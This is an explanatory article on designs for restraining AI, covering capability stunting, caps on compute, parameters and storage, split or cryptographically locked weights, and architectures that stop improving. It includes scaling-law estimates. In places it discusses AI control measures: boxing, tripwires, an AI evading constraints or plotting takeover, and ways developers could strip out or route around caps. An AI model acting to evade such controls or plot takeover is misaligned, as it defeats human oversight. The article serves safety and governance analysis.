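# Limiting AI capability by design: capped architectures, split parameters and cryptographic binding

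## What does it mean to limit an AI by design?

Limiting an AI by design means restraining it through the way it is built. Some proposals cap the system's ability. Others split the numbers that make up the system among many holders so that nobody has all of them, and others use cryptography and special chips to control who can run or change the system. In each case, the restraint is meant to be part of the system and keep working when nobody is watching. Many of these proposals come from forum posts or from organisations that sell the technology, so it matters who makes each claim and whether anybody else has checked it.

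### A model small enough to write down

A present-day AI system is a very long calculation whose constants come out of an automatic procedure and not from a programmer. A model that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area is about the shortest version that still has all the parts:

price = w × area + b

*Parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. This model has two, w and b, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. The *architecture* is the fixed plan of the calculation, which specifies the layers, their connections and the operations that use the parameters. In this model, it consists of one multiplication and one addition.

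Training works by correction. Suppose w starts at 2 and b at 10, with prices in thousands of euros. For a flat of 50 square metres the model gives 110, but the flat sold for 160. The training procedure multiplies the error (50) by a small step size (say 0.0001) and by the input (50), then adds the result, 0.25, to w. No input multiplies b, so b grows by only 0.005. The estimate for the same flat is now about 122.5, which is closer to the sale price. After many such corrections on many flats, w might settle near 3 and b near 10. Running the model, which engineers call inference, is simpler because it only calculates a price from an area and doesn't change w or b.

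*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The correction above took seven operations: two for the estimate, one for the error and four for the two adjustments. A thousand passes over a hundred flats would take 700,000 FLOP. Proposals to regulate the largest AI models often set their threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

*Distillation* means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. A rival who has never seen w or b can ask the finished model for two prices, 160 for 50 square metres and 310 for 100, and work out from the difference that w is 3 and b is 10. A large model's outputs don't reveal its parameters as completely, but a new model trained on enough of them can learn to do much of what the original does.

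### Ability, copies, use and retraining

The flat-price model already has a limit on how able it can become. If prices in a city rise steadily with size up to 100 square metres and then level off, a straight line cannot fit both parts, however many sales records or training steps are added. A *capability ceiling* is a level of ability that a system cannot pass, however much compute or data it gets. The ceiling is easy to prove for a straight line, but it is much harder to give a system that writes software a ceiling at a level chosen in advance.

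A design can also limit who holds a complete copy. Suppose Ana keeps w and Ben keeps b. Ana multiplies 50 by 3 and sends Ben 150, Ben adds 10, and the customer gets 160, the same result as from an undivided model. Neither Ana nor Ben has a complete model to sell or lose. But as long as they cooperate, the model prices flats as well as before, and any danger its estimates posed before the split remains.

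Another kind of limit controls who can use the model. Ben might keep b in a chip that performs the addition only after it receives this month's code, so whoever issues the codes decides who can run the model. Someone who holds both numbers can also keep correcting them, using sales from another city or, in a more serious case, material on a subject the makers deliberately left out. A fourth kind of limit therefore applies to further training. Some researchers try to find parameters for which retraining towards a forbidden ability is slow or ruins the model.

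People often describe all four as "limiting AI capability", though only the ceiling does that directly. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build the next one, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The wait may slow the company down, but it doesn't change what the model can do.

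### From stunting to cryptography

The best-known early treatment of deliberately weakened AI is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked how the builders of a machine far cleverer than themselves could keep it from doing catastrophic harm. One family of answers is capability control, which restricts what an AI can do. The EA Forum's entry *Capability control method* contrasts it with motivation selection, which restricts what the AI wants to do. Bostrom thought that either would have to be in place before the machine became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain.

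John Danaher summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, and described four forms of capability control. Boxing limits the AI's contact with the world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are tests that shut the project down if the AI crosses a threshold. The fourth, *stunting*, is the direct precursor of the capability ceiling and involves running the AI on slow hardware, giving it less memory, or restricting the data it can process.

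Bostrom objects that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. Restricting data is also difficult because nobody knows how much an AI could learn from a dataset that seems narrow. An AI that sees only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about the wider world from them, or work it out by reasoning alone.

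Readers soon ran into this dilemma. A comment on *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on the book, proposed a stunted AI with a blacklist of taboo subjects, including programming languages, and a monitor to interrupt any thought that touched them. Another commenter replied that grasping structure is probably integral to general intelligence, so the taboo on programming languages might be impossible to impose. The same commenter added that an AI with no access to its own code could still build something cleverer in its memory. Neither commenter had a system to test these ideas on. Still, the exchange shows why removing only the dangerous part of an AI is harder than it sounds, since the dangerous and useful parts may depend on the same abilities.

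The reading-group post also objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, and that someone less careful may overtake the restrained system with an unrestrained one. This objection applies to every design in this field. The post compares such measures to slowing AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better, and allows that a controlled AI might be useful enough to get the world to a more stable position. The idea of stunting persisted, partly under the name "artificial stupidity", which *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) treats as one of two contrasting paradigms of AI safety.

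Bostrom's chapter also discusses cryptography, but as a way to reward the AI. The AI's final goal would be to receive secret strings of numbers, which its makers generate in advance and destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string would bring 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can have, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on, so that no long-term plot could be worth much compared with the next reward. If misbehaving always carried at least a 2% risk of losing that reward, and cooperating carried a risk of less than 1%, the AI would cooperate. Bostrom doubted that this would be enough, since an AI might, for instance, come to distrust the people who hold the strings and take precautions against them. The scheme changes the AI's incentives without limiting its abilities.

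*Superintelligence 13* points to a different use of cryptography, a proposal by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for a cryptographic box that would stop an AI from interacting with its environment, and lists building such a box as an open research question. This was closer to later designs, which encrypt the parameters themselves or divide them among several parties. Bostrom wanted to restrain an AI that might turn on its makers, whereas these later designs mostly restrict which people can copy, run or retrain the model.

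### Limits inside the system and rules outside it

Interest in restraining AI by any means rose sharply in 2026 because progress was fast and appeared to be accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its gains, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's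 *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*.

The METR figure rests on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's broader estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also points to a speed-up, with strong evidence of one since 2023 in three of four measures.

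A cap on compute alone would not stop progress that comes from using AI in research. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in the models' progress, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it called that figure uncertain.

Nearly all the proposals made in response were rules rather than designs. A rule restricts what people may do with a system without changing the system itself. Amodei's June 2026 framework is a form of licensing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes duties for developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, with a government agency that could block a model or pull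 it from the market. Rules can also forbid the activity, either temporarily (a moratorium) or permanently (a ban). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A rule applies to everyone in a jurisdiction, including developers who would never choose a restrained design. But someone has to notice breaches and act on them, and the people it binds can press to loosen it. For example, Amodei had recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but his company, Anthropic, adopted one of 14. A limit built into a system needs no inspector for the copies that have it, but it does not constrain developers who build without it. The two approaches can be combined, since a law could require a particular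 design, and most of the designs would probably need such a law before a profitable company adopted them.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is a middle case because it is worded as a ceiling. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until monitoring catches up, and to state those limits partly as perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not trained on. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in the Free Press Journal, reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the models in which the company saw "transformative" abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual,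 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the right token and 0.8 to 45%.

Developers would have to stop at the agreed number themselves, because nothing in the architecture would enforce it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also does not specify the milestone that would lift the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. The number also covers only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score much alike on it despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. A cap just below GPT-4's score would have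 allowed nearly all of that progress.

### What to ask of a proposal

An assessment of any design should first establish which of the four limits it provides, because a scheme that prevents copying may come with a false claim that it also limits what the AI can do.

Bostrom noted that a physically contained AI does less, which some sponsors and developers will not tolerate, and that a team whose tripwires keep halting its work may grow impatient and undermine the tripwires. Encrypted or divided systems can also be slower and more expensive. A design that makes a model many times more expensive to run competes with the same model without the restraint.

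Designs for limiting AI also differ in who has to cooperate. Some need only one willing developer, while others need chip makers, several independent keepers of parameters, or every serious competitor in the world. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* who wrote as a political scientist complained that the technical discussion was full of "we" and "us", when politics always includes a "them" with partly conflicting values and incomplete information. Minyang Jiang, a strategy officer at the lending company Credibly, made a commercial version of this argument to PYMNTS in 2026, saying that pulling back gives an advantage to competitors who don't.

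The last question is whether someone can get around the limit by retraining the model or imitating it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* roughly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the leaders. That learning includes distillation, published ideas, stolen secrets and efficiency gains that others have already proven. Locking the parameters blocks only some of these routes. For example, however carefully Ana and Ben guard w and b, a customer with two price quotes can still work out both numbers.

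## Does capping an AI's size, memory or speed cap what it can do?

The most direct way to limit an AI's ability by design is to cap something easier to measure, such as its memory, parameter count, training compute or running speed. These quantities are only proxies for ability. A cap on parameters, for example, holds ability down only until someone learns to get more out of the same number of parameters.

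### A machine held to human limits

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quantifies Bostrom's idea of stunting. It proposes surveying the limits of the human brain and building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has, to stay at or below them. The term "artificial stupidity" comes from chatbots that make deliberate typing errors and video game characters that miss their first shot so that the player can keep up.

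Their tightest limit is on storage. At one bit per synapse, the brain might hold up to 10^15 bits, but a machine could store the same knowledge more compactly, so they recommend far less. They adopt Alan Turing's 1950 guess that 10^7 bits, a little over a megabyte, would be a feasible size for a machine that can pass for a human in conversation. They consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe, because a machine with that much storage could hold most of the English Wikipedia. The capped machine's working memory would hold two or three pointers to items in its long-term store, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The machine would also have to wait about 100 milliseconds before taking in a complex image, and longer before choosing among many options.

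Bostrom estimates that the human brain performs at most 10^17 operations per second, but keeping an AI below that speed guarantees little about what it can do. Evolution did not make the brain's procedures optimal, so a better-organised machine could do more with fewer operations. Hardware limits alone only guard against a machine that thinks like a person but faster. A slow machine might still think better than we do, or buy extra computing power online.

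So Trazzi and Yampolskiy add limits in software. The machine could not rewrite its own code, and its designers would give it human cognitive biases. The planning fallacy (underestimating how long things take) is supposed to spoil any plan for a takeover. The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how many others are watching them, is supposed to keep the machine well behaved when nobody is watching. Some of these biases could easily backfire. A machine with the planning fallacy might attempt a takeover that a better planner would have given up as hopeless, and the "conservatism" that preserves good initial values would also preserve bad ones. The paper contains no experiments, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a system under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent.

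### A limit on parameters

A short forum post, *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, proposes a limit of "a couple hundred billion parameters". It argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, so people would lose little by stopping at an AI with an IQ of 150, which could do almost every human task flawlessly, except perhaps scientific research. The makers of software for building neural networks, such as PyTorch, would enforce the limit by writing it into their packages.

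One commenter doubted the claim of diminishing returns, because going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy matters a great deal in driving or medical advice, and developers could plausibly argue that the limit was killing people. The same commenter thought enforcement would fail. Much of the software is open source, so users can delete the check, or leave it in place and run the model a few layers at a time so that no fragment exceeds the limit. Someone else suggested limiting chip size, which is harder to evade, but a reply pointed out that this would also restrict people who only want to train simple models.

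I expect a government that cared enough could at least partly fix the enforcement problem. The other objection in the thread is harder to fix. Nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become, and the first models of any size are unlikely to be close to the best possible.

### A limit on arithmetic and running speed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to cap computation. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) suggested 10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4, as a possible boundary between AI that competes with typical people and AI that surpasses them. He estimated that such a system needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. The figures are loosely consistent, since 30 years at 10^16 FLOP per second comes to about 10^25 FLOP.

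Aguirre's current figures are much higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes adjustable hard limits, starting at 10^27 FLOP for the total compute behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP per second for running the model. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre also wants security features built into the relevant chips, which a handful of companies make, to help enforce the law.

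At the time, 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer who had reached a tenth of the cap would hit it in under a year and a half. The speed limit is even looser. By Aguirre's earlier figures, it would let a system like GPT-4 process text at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. He intends the caps as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence, and says they are unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless set quite low. For AGI, he relies mainly on liability and licensing.

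### What each cap leaves free

A rule of thumb connects the quantities in these proposals:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. (Some newer architectures use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

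A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 8.3 trillion tokens uses about 10^25 FLOP. If the law caps only the parameters, the developer can train the same model on ten times as much text and use 10^26 FLOP. If it caps only the text, the developer can build a bigger model. A cap on the product of the two closes both routes but lets the developer choose the split. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, published in 2022, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. A cap on speed does not limit total training compute. None of these caps covers the quality of the text, the training method or what people do with the finished model.

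### How quickly training gets cheaper

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If a new method gets the same result as the old one with a third of the arithmetic, the developer's *effective compute* has tripled, even though the actual compute has not changed.

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared each model's size and amount of training text with its perplexity on standard texts. The compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers pre-training, the first stage of training, but not gains from later stages.

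Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that DeepMind funded, arrived at about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average came out at 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The weak spot is k, which rests on twelve models from three families. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

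The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team studies how states could halt AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several ability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. The overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

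This method is sensitive to outlier models and errors in compute estimates. For one ability level, it yields an absurd 30,000-fold yearly fall in the compute needed. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed the high result to two models that used compute inefficiently, but withdrew the claim after the author removed both and got 16× and 44× per year. The commenter still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3× per year is too low for catch-up progress.

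Much of the disagreement arises because MIRI's estimate concerns "catching up", or how little compute somebody needs to repeat what a leader has already done. A follower can copy published methods and distil the leader's models. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, because it relates ability to the compute of the final training run and distillation brings in compute spent elsewhere. The estimates also cover different years and stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter that reviews all of these estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and warns that the number "might change depending on the day".

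Suppose a government caps training at 10^25 FLOP and never adjusts the cap. The middle column gives the compute developers would have needed to get the same result with the methods they had when the cap began. The last column gives how low the government would have to set the cap to keep ability where it was.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effect of 10^25 FLOP after three years | Cap that would hold ability steady |
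|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 20× | 8.0 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

With sixfold annual gains, a cap at GPT-4's level would permit more capable systems after three years than Aguirre's 10^27 cap did at the start.

The bottom row probably overstates the danger under a cap that binds everyone. Distillation can reproduce an ability with less compute, but only after some model has reached it. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers match the best model with less compute but not surpass it. This is a reason to set a cap early. Models larger than 10^25 FLOP already exist, so if a cap were set at that level today, developers below it could still learn from those models' outputs.

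Efficiency gains also undermine a cap on parameters or storage. In July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B became the first model in MIRI's data to score 25 on a widely used index of ten benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scores 21.5. Its 405 billion parameters would have broken the forum's limit. Within a year, EXAONE 4.0 had reached the same level with 1.2 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes up 2.4 gigabytes, well under the 10 that Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought a machine should never exceed. The critic in MIRI's comments found EXAONE's score baffling, and tuning to the benchmarks may explain some of it. In a less extreme example from the post, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, with a tenth of the training compute and fewer than half the parameters.

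### More thinking with the same parameters

The smaller Qwen model gets some of its advantage from writing far more before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the model it beat. Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps in which they can try an approach, notice an error and start again, all without any change to their parameters. A commenter on MIRI's post noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the same index with reasoning and 41 without it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning improved early models' results on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

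A cap on total compute hardly limits how long a model can reason. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, less than training does, because the parameters aren't being updated. For a model with 200 billion parameters, a million tokens of reasoning take 4 × 10^17 FLOP, one 25-millionth of the compute used to train it at the 10^25 cap. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP counts the compute for running a model as well as training it, but a model that used half of that in training could still spend nearly two months on one answer at the top permitted speed. At that speed, the 200-billion-parameter model could process about 250 million tokens a second. A much lower speed limit would make long reasoning slow, and too slow to be useful for some purposes, but a patient user could still wait for the answer.

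Tools and outside memory add ability in a similar way. A model that can call a calculator does not need to have learned long division. A *scaffold*, an ordinary program that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its outputs back in as new prompts, can save notes to a file and retrieve them later, so the whole system can store far more than the model alone. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit does not prevent this, because a machine with one megabyte of memory can still look up anything on Wikipedia if it has a web connection. The designers would have to apply the limit to everything the machine can reach, which would remove most of its usefulness.

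The most dangerous kinds of reasoning may need so much compute that only large data centres can supply it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes this point and notes that inspectors would already be watching such centres under an international agreement. But a frontier model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. MIRI's efficiency post also argues that the cost of running a model seldom deters anyone, and cites a study in which an AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

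### Buying time with a cap that keeps falling

Defenders of compute caps concede most of this. In a footnote to his 2025 chapter, Aguirre says that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a limit would not be useful for very long. He replies that the plan gains "valuable time", and that a limit can come down as methods improve. Barnett also says that the threshold must fall whenever it becomes possible to train dangerous models below it.

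A 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much a fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the paper's scale, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were frozen, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year, so a year of ordinary progress would take a little under two years. This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for the frozen case is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, which means the same progress could take anywhere from 13 months to five and a half years.

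There is some reason to hope for the slower end, because better methods may depend on more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that bring larger gains at larger scale: the switch from the older LSTM architecture to the transformer that language models now use, and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. In one comparison, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If these gains come largely from scaling up, a freeze on compute would slow them too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar finding by a University of Chicago team, that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

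I would not rely heavily on this. The experiments behind the LSTM comparison stop at 10^18 FLOP, and the main result extrapolates from there to 10^23. Better training data may account for much of recent progress, and Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, developers would also keep every gain from scaling up to that point.

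Lowering the cap makes supervision harder, because it has to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, a modest rate: a training run that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors can find a hall with 10,000 chips more easily than ten rooms with 1,000 each. Barnett expects supervision to eventually become infeasible if the trend continues, for instance when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

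He therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict research into more efficient methods if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. Governments would then be limiting what people may investigate as well as limiting machines, and this approach would work far less well once AI systems did the research themselves. If anybody could build a useful architecture that stopped improving at a fixed level by itself, neither a falling cap nor interviews would be needed for it.

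## Could there be a useful kind of AI that stops improving at a fixed level?

*Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, a forum post from the end of 2024, proposes looking for a "tuned dead end", a way of building AI that does useful work, stays short of human intelligence and cannot go further unless its developers start again from scratch. The law would require every general-purpose AI above some amount of compute to use this design. The author, who wrote the post as the final project for an AI safety course, guesses that compute caps will stop working in 10 to 20 years, as human-level AI comes within reach of small, cheap devices.

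### A dead end on purpose

The name comes from a thought experiment in philosophy. In the post's version, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a library of every possible Chinese conversation and answers letters by looking up a suitable reply. The post's author is interested only in the library's hopeless inefficiency, not in the philosophers' debate about whether the room understands Chinese. With 3,000 characters there are about 6 × 10^34 possible messages of ten characters, and each further character multiplies that number by 3,000. Faster chips and tidier code would hardly help an AI that depended on such a library. The author wants to deliberately build a milder barrier of this kind into an AI.

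The method would have to stay limited even when developers try many small changes and keep the ones that help. This would happen if they reached a low level of capability from which every small change made the system worse. A regulator could then let them experiment freely. If a developer instead adds a limiter to a method that could go further, somebody else can remove the limiter.

Below its ceiling, the method would also have to achieve more with a given amount of compute than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that produced today's language models. A company that expected the government to stop it from scaling up anyway would then profit from switching early. In the post's proposal, the method should also scale "horizontally", so that bigger systems keep learning more facts and more specific skills, because otherwise deep learning would always be the only option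 for some tasks. Only "vertical" scaling, the growth of a general ability to combine those facts and skills, should stop.

The author doesn't know of a method that meets both requirements. The nearest examples in the post are the statistical models that data analysts use, which often beat neural networks on the analysts' own problems but cannot learn patterns as broad and complex as deep learning can. They are evidence that some methods stop improving, but not that any stops just below human level. The post reports no experiments but suggests some. One is to build a language model from decision trees (long chains of yes-or-no questions about the input), measure how its performance grows with compute, and find the size at which an ordinary GPT model matches it. The author expects the tree model to perform too poorly to teach anyone much.

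In the post, the author had imagined a method that beats deep learning by extracting more information from its training data. A few months later, the author commented that language models' pre-training was "probably already pretty statistically efficient". If so, this approach offers no substantial advantage. That would rule out one way of meeting the economic requirement, but it would not affect the rest of the proposal.

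### Two curves that cross

An invented example shows what the post is asking for. *Loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Researchers often find that loss falls with training compute C along a curve of the form

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly the second term shrinks as C grows, and the floor is the loss that remains however large C becomes. Suppose the ordinary method has a loss of 1.5 + 2 × C^(−0.1) and the limited one has a loss of 2.0 + C^(−0.3), with C in arbitrary units.

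| Compute C | Loss, ordinary method | Loss, limited method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.09 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

The ordinary method would need about 110 times as much compute to match the limited method's loss at C = 1,000, which gives the limited method an economic advantage at that scale. The curves meet at about C = 750,000, and after that the limited method stalls. No amount of compute gets it to a loss of 1.9, which the ordinary method reaches with about 10 million units.

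The example also shows why a floor would be sturdier than a compute cap. If someone makes the limited method ten times more efficient, its formula becomes 2.0 + (10C)^(−0.3). This halves the second term at every level of compute but leaves the 2.0 unchanged. Under a compute cap, the same discovery would have the same effect as raising the cap tenfold.

However, a floor in loss is only a proxy for a ceiling on ability. Part of the floor exists because text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have that much loss. Loss also doesn't measure most of what later stages of training add, as with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator would need a method that produces models whose ability levels off on the dangerous tasks, and nobody has a formula for that.

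### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent networks and transformers are the best-studied rival architectures for language models. A recurrent network such as the LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, which it carries forward. A transformer uses *attention*, which lets each new token draw directly on every earlier one. This takes more computation, since doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

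*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs matched transformers with the same number of parameters at predicting tokens near the start of a passage, but did worse on later ones. This fits the idea that an LSTM's fixed-size summary of earlier text fills up. The paper, which came mostly from OpenAI, helped persuade the industry to build ever larger transformers.

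For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured how this gap changes with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted these curves:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's loss above the floor by about 19%, and the LSTM's by about 14%. The two curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP if they are extended well below the range of the experiments. A modern AI chip can do that much computation in about a hundredth of a second. So the LSTM may have the early lead that the Chinese room proposal requires, but only for models too small to be useful.

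Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the minimum loss that each architecture's curve approaches and got about 1.9 every time, so on this evidence the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer but isn't limited to a higher loss. Extrapolating the curves suggests that reaching a loss of 2.9 takes the transformer about 6 × 10^20 FLOP and the LSTM about 7 × 10^23, roughly a thousand times as much. At the recent fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs, a developer could make up that difference in a little over four years.

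These extrapolations are fragile. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The shared floor of 1.9 is also uncertain, because they compare the two architectures at much higher losses, 5.3 and 4.4. If the LSTM's true floor were a few tenths higher, it would be hard to tell from models this small. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that changes in the exponents contributed almost nothing to progress in language models, although they used published results rather than controlled experiments.

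### Dead ends that reopened

Recurrent networks later caught up with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a redesigned recurrent network, the xLSTM, with transformers in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. It uses less compute than attention does to combine information from different parts of a text, so the same budget can train a larger model.

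Some of the team work for NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM. The team trained both architectures with a recipe derived from the xLSTM's own, and the transformer was a Llama 2 type from 2023, so a rival team might find a smaller advantage for the xLSTM. Still, a government that had approved recurrent networks in 2020 as a safe dead end would have had reason to regret it five years later. The xLSTM is a new design rather than a small adjustment, but it is still a recurrent network, and a law would have to specify how much redesign turns a permitted method into a forbidden one.

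Mixed designs make that line harder to draw. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that is largely comparable to the transformer Olmo 3, but with recurrent layers in place of some attention layers. It did better than Olmo 3 on standard evaluations. The paper also proves that such hybrids can carry out tasks, including forms of code execution, that neither pure transformers nor the simpler recurrent networks can.

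Some architectures do seem to stall. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten designs and found that the best one can change with scale. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the ALBERT design got worse as it grew, and that some less compute-intensive substitutes for attention improved only erratically. Alternatives sometimes beat the standard transformer at particular sizes. This is the closest match to the invented example, but industry abandoned these designs instead of spending years trying to fix them, so nobody knows how robust their limits are.

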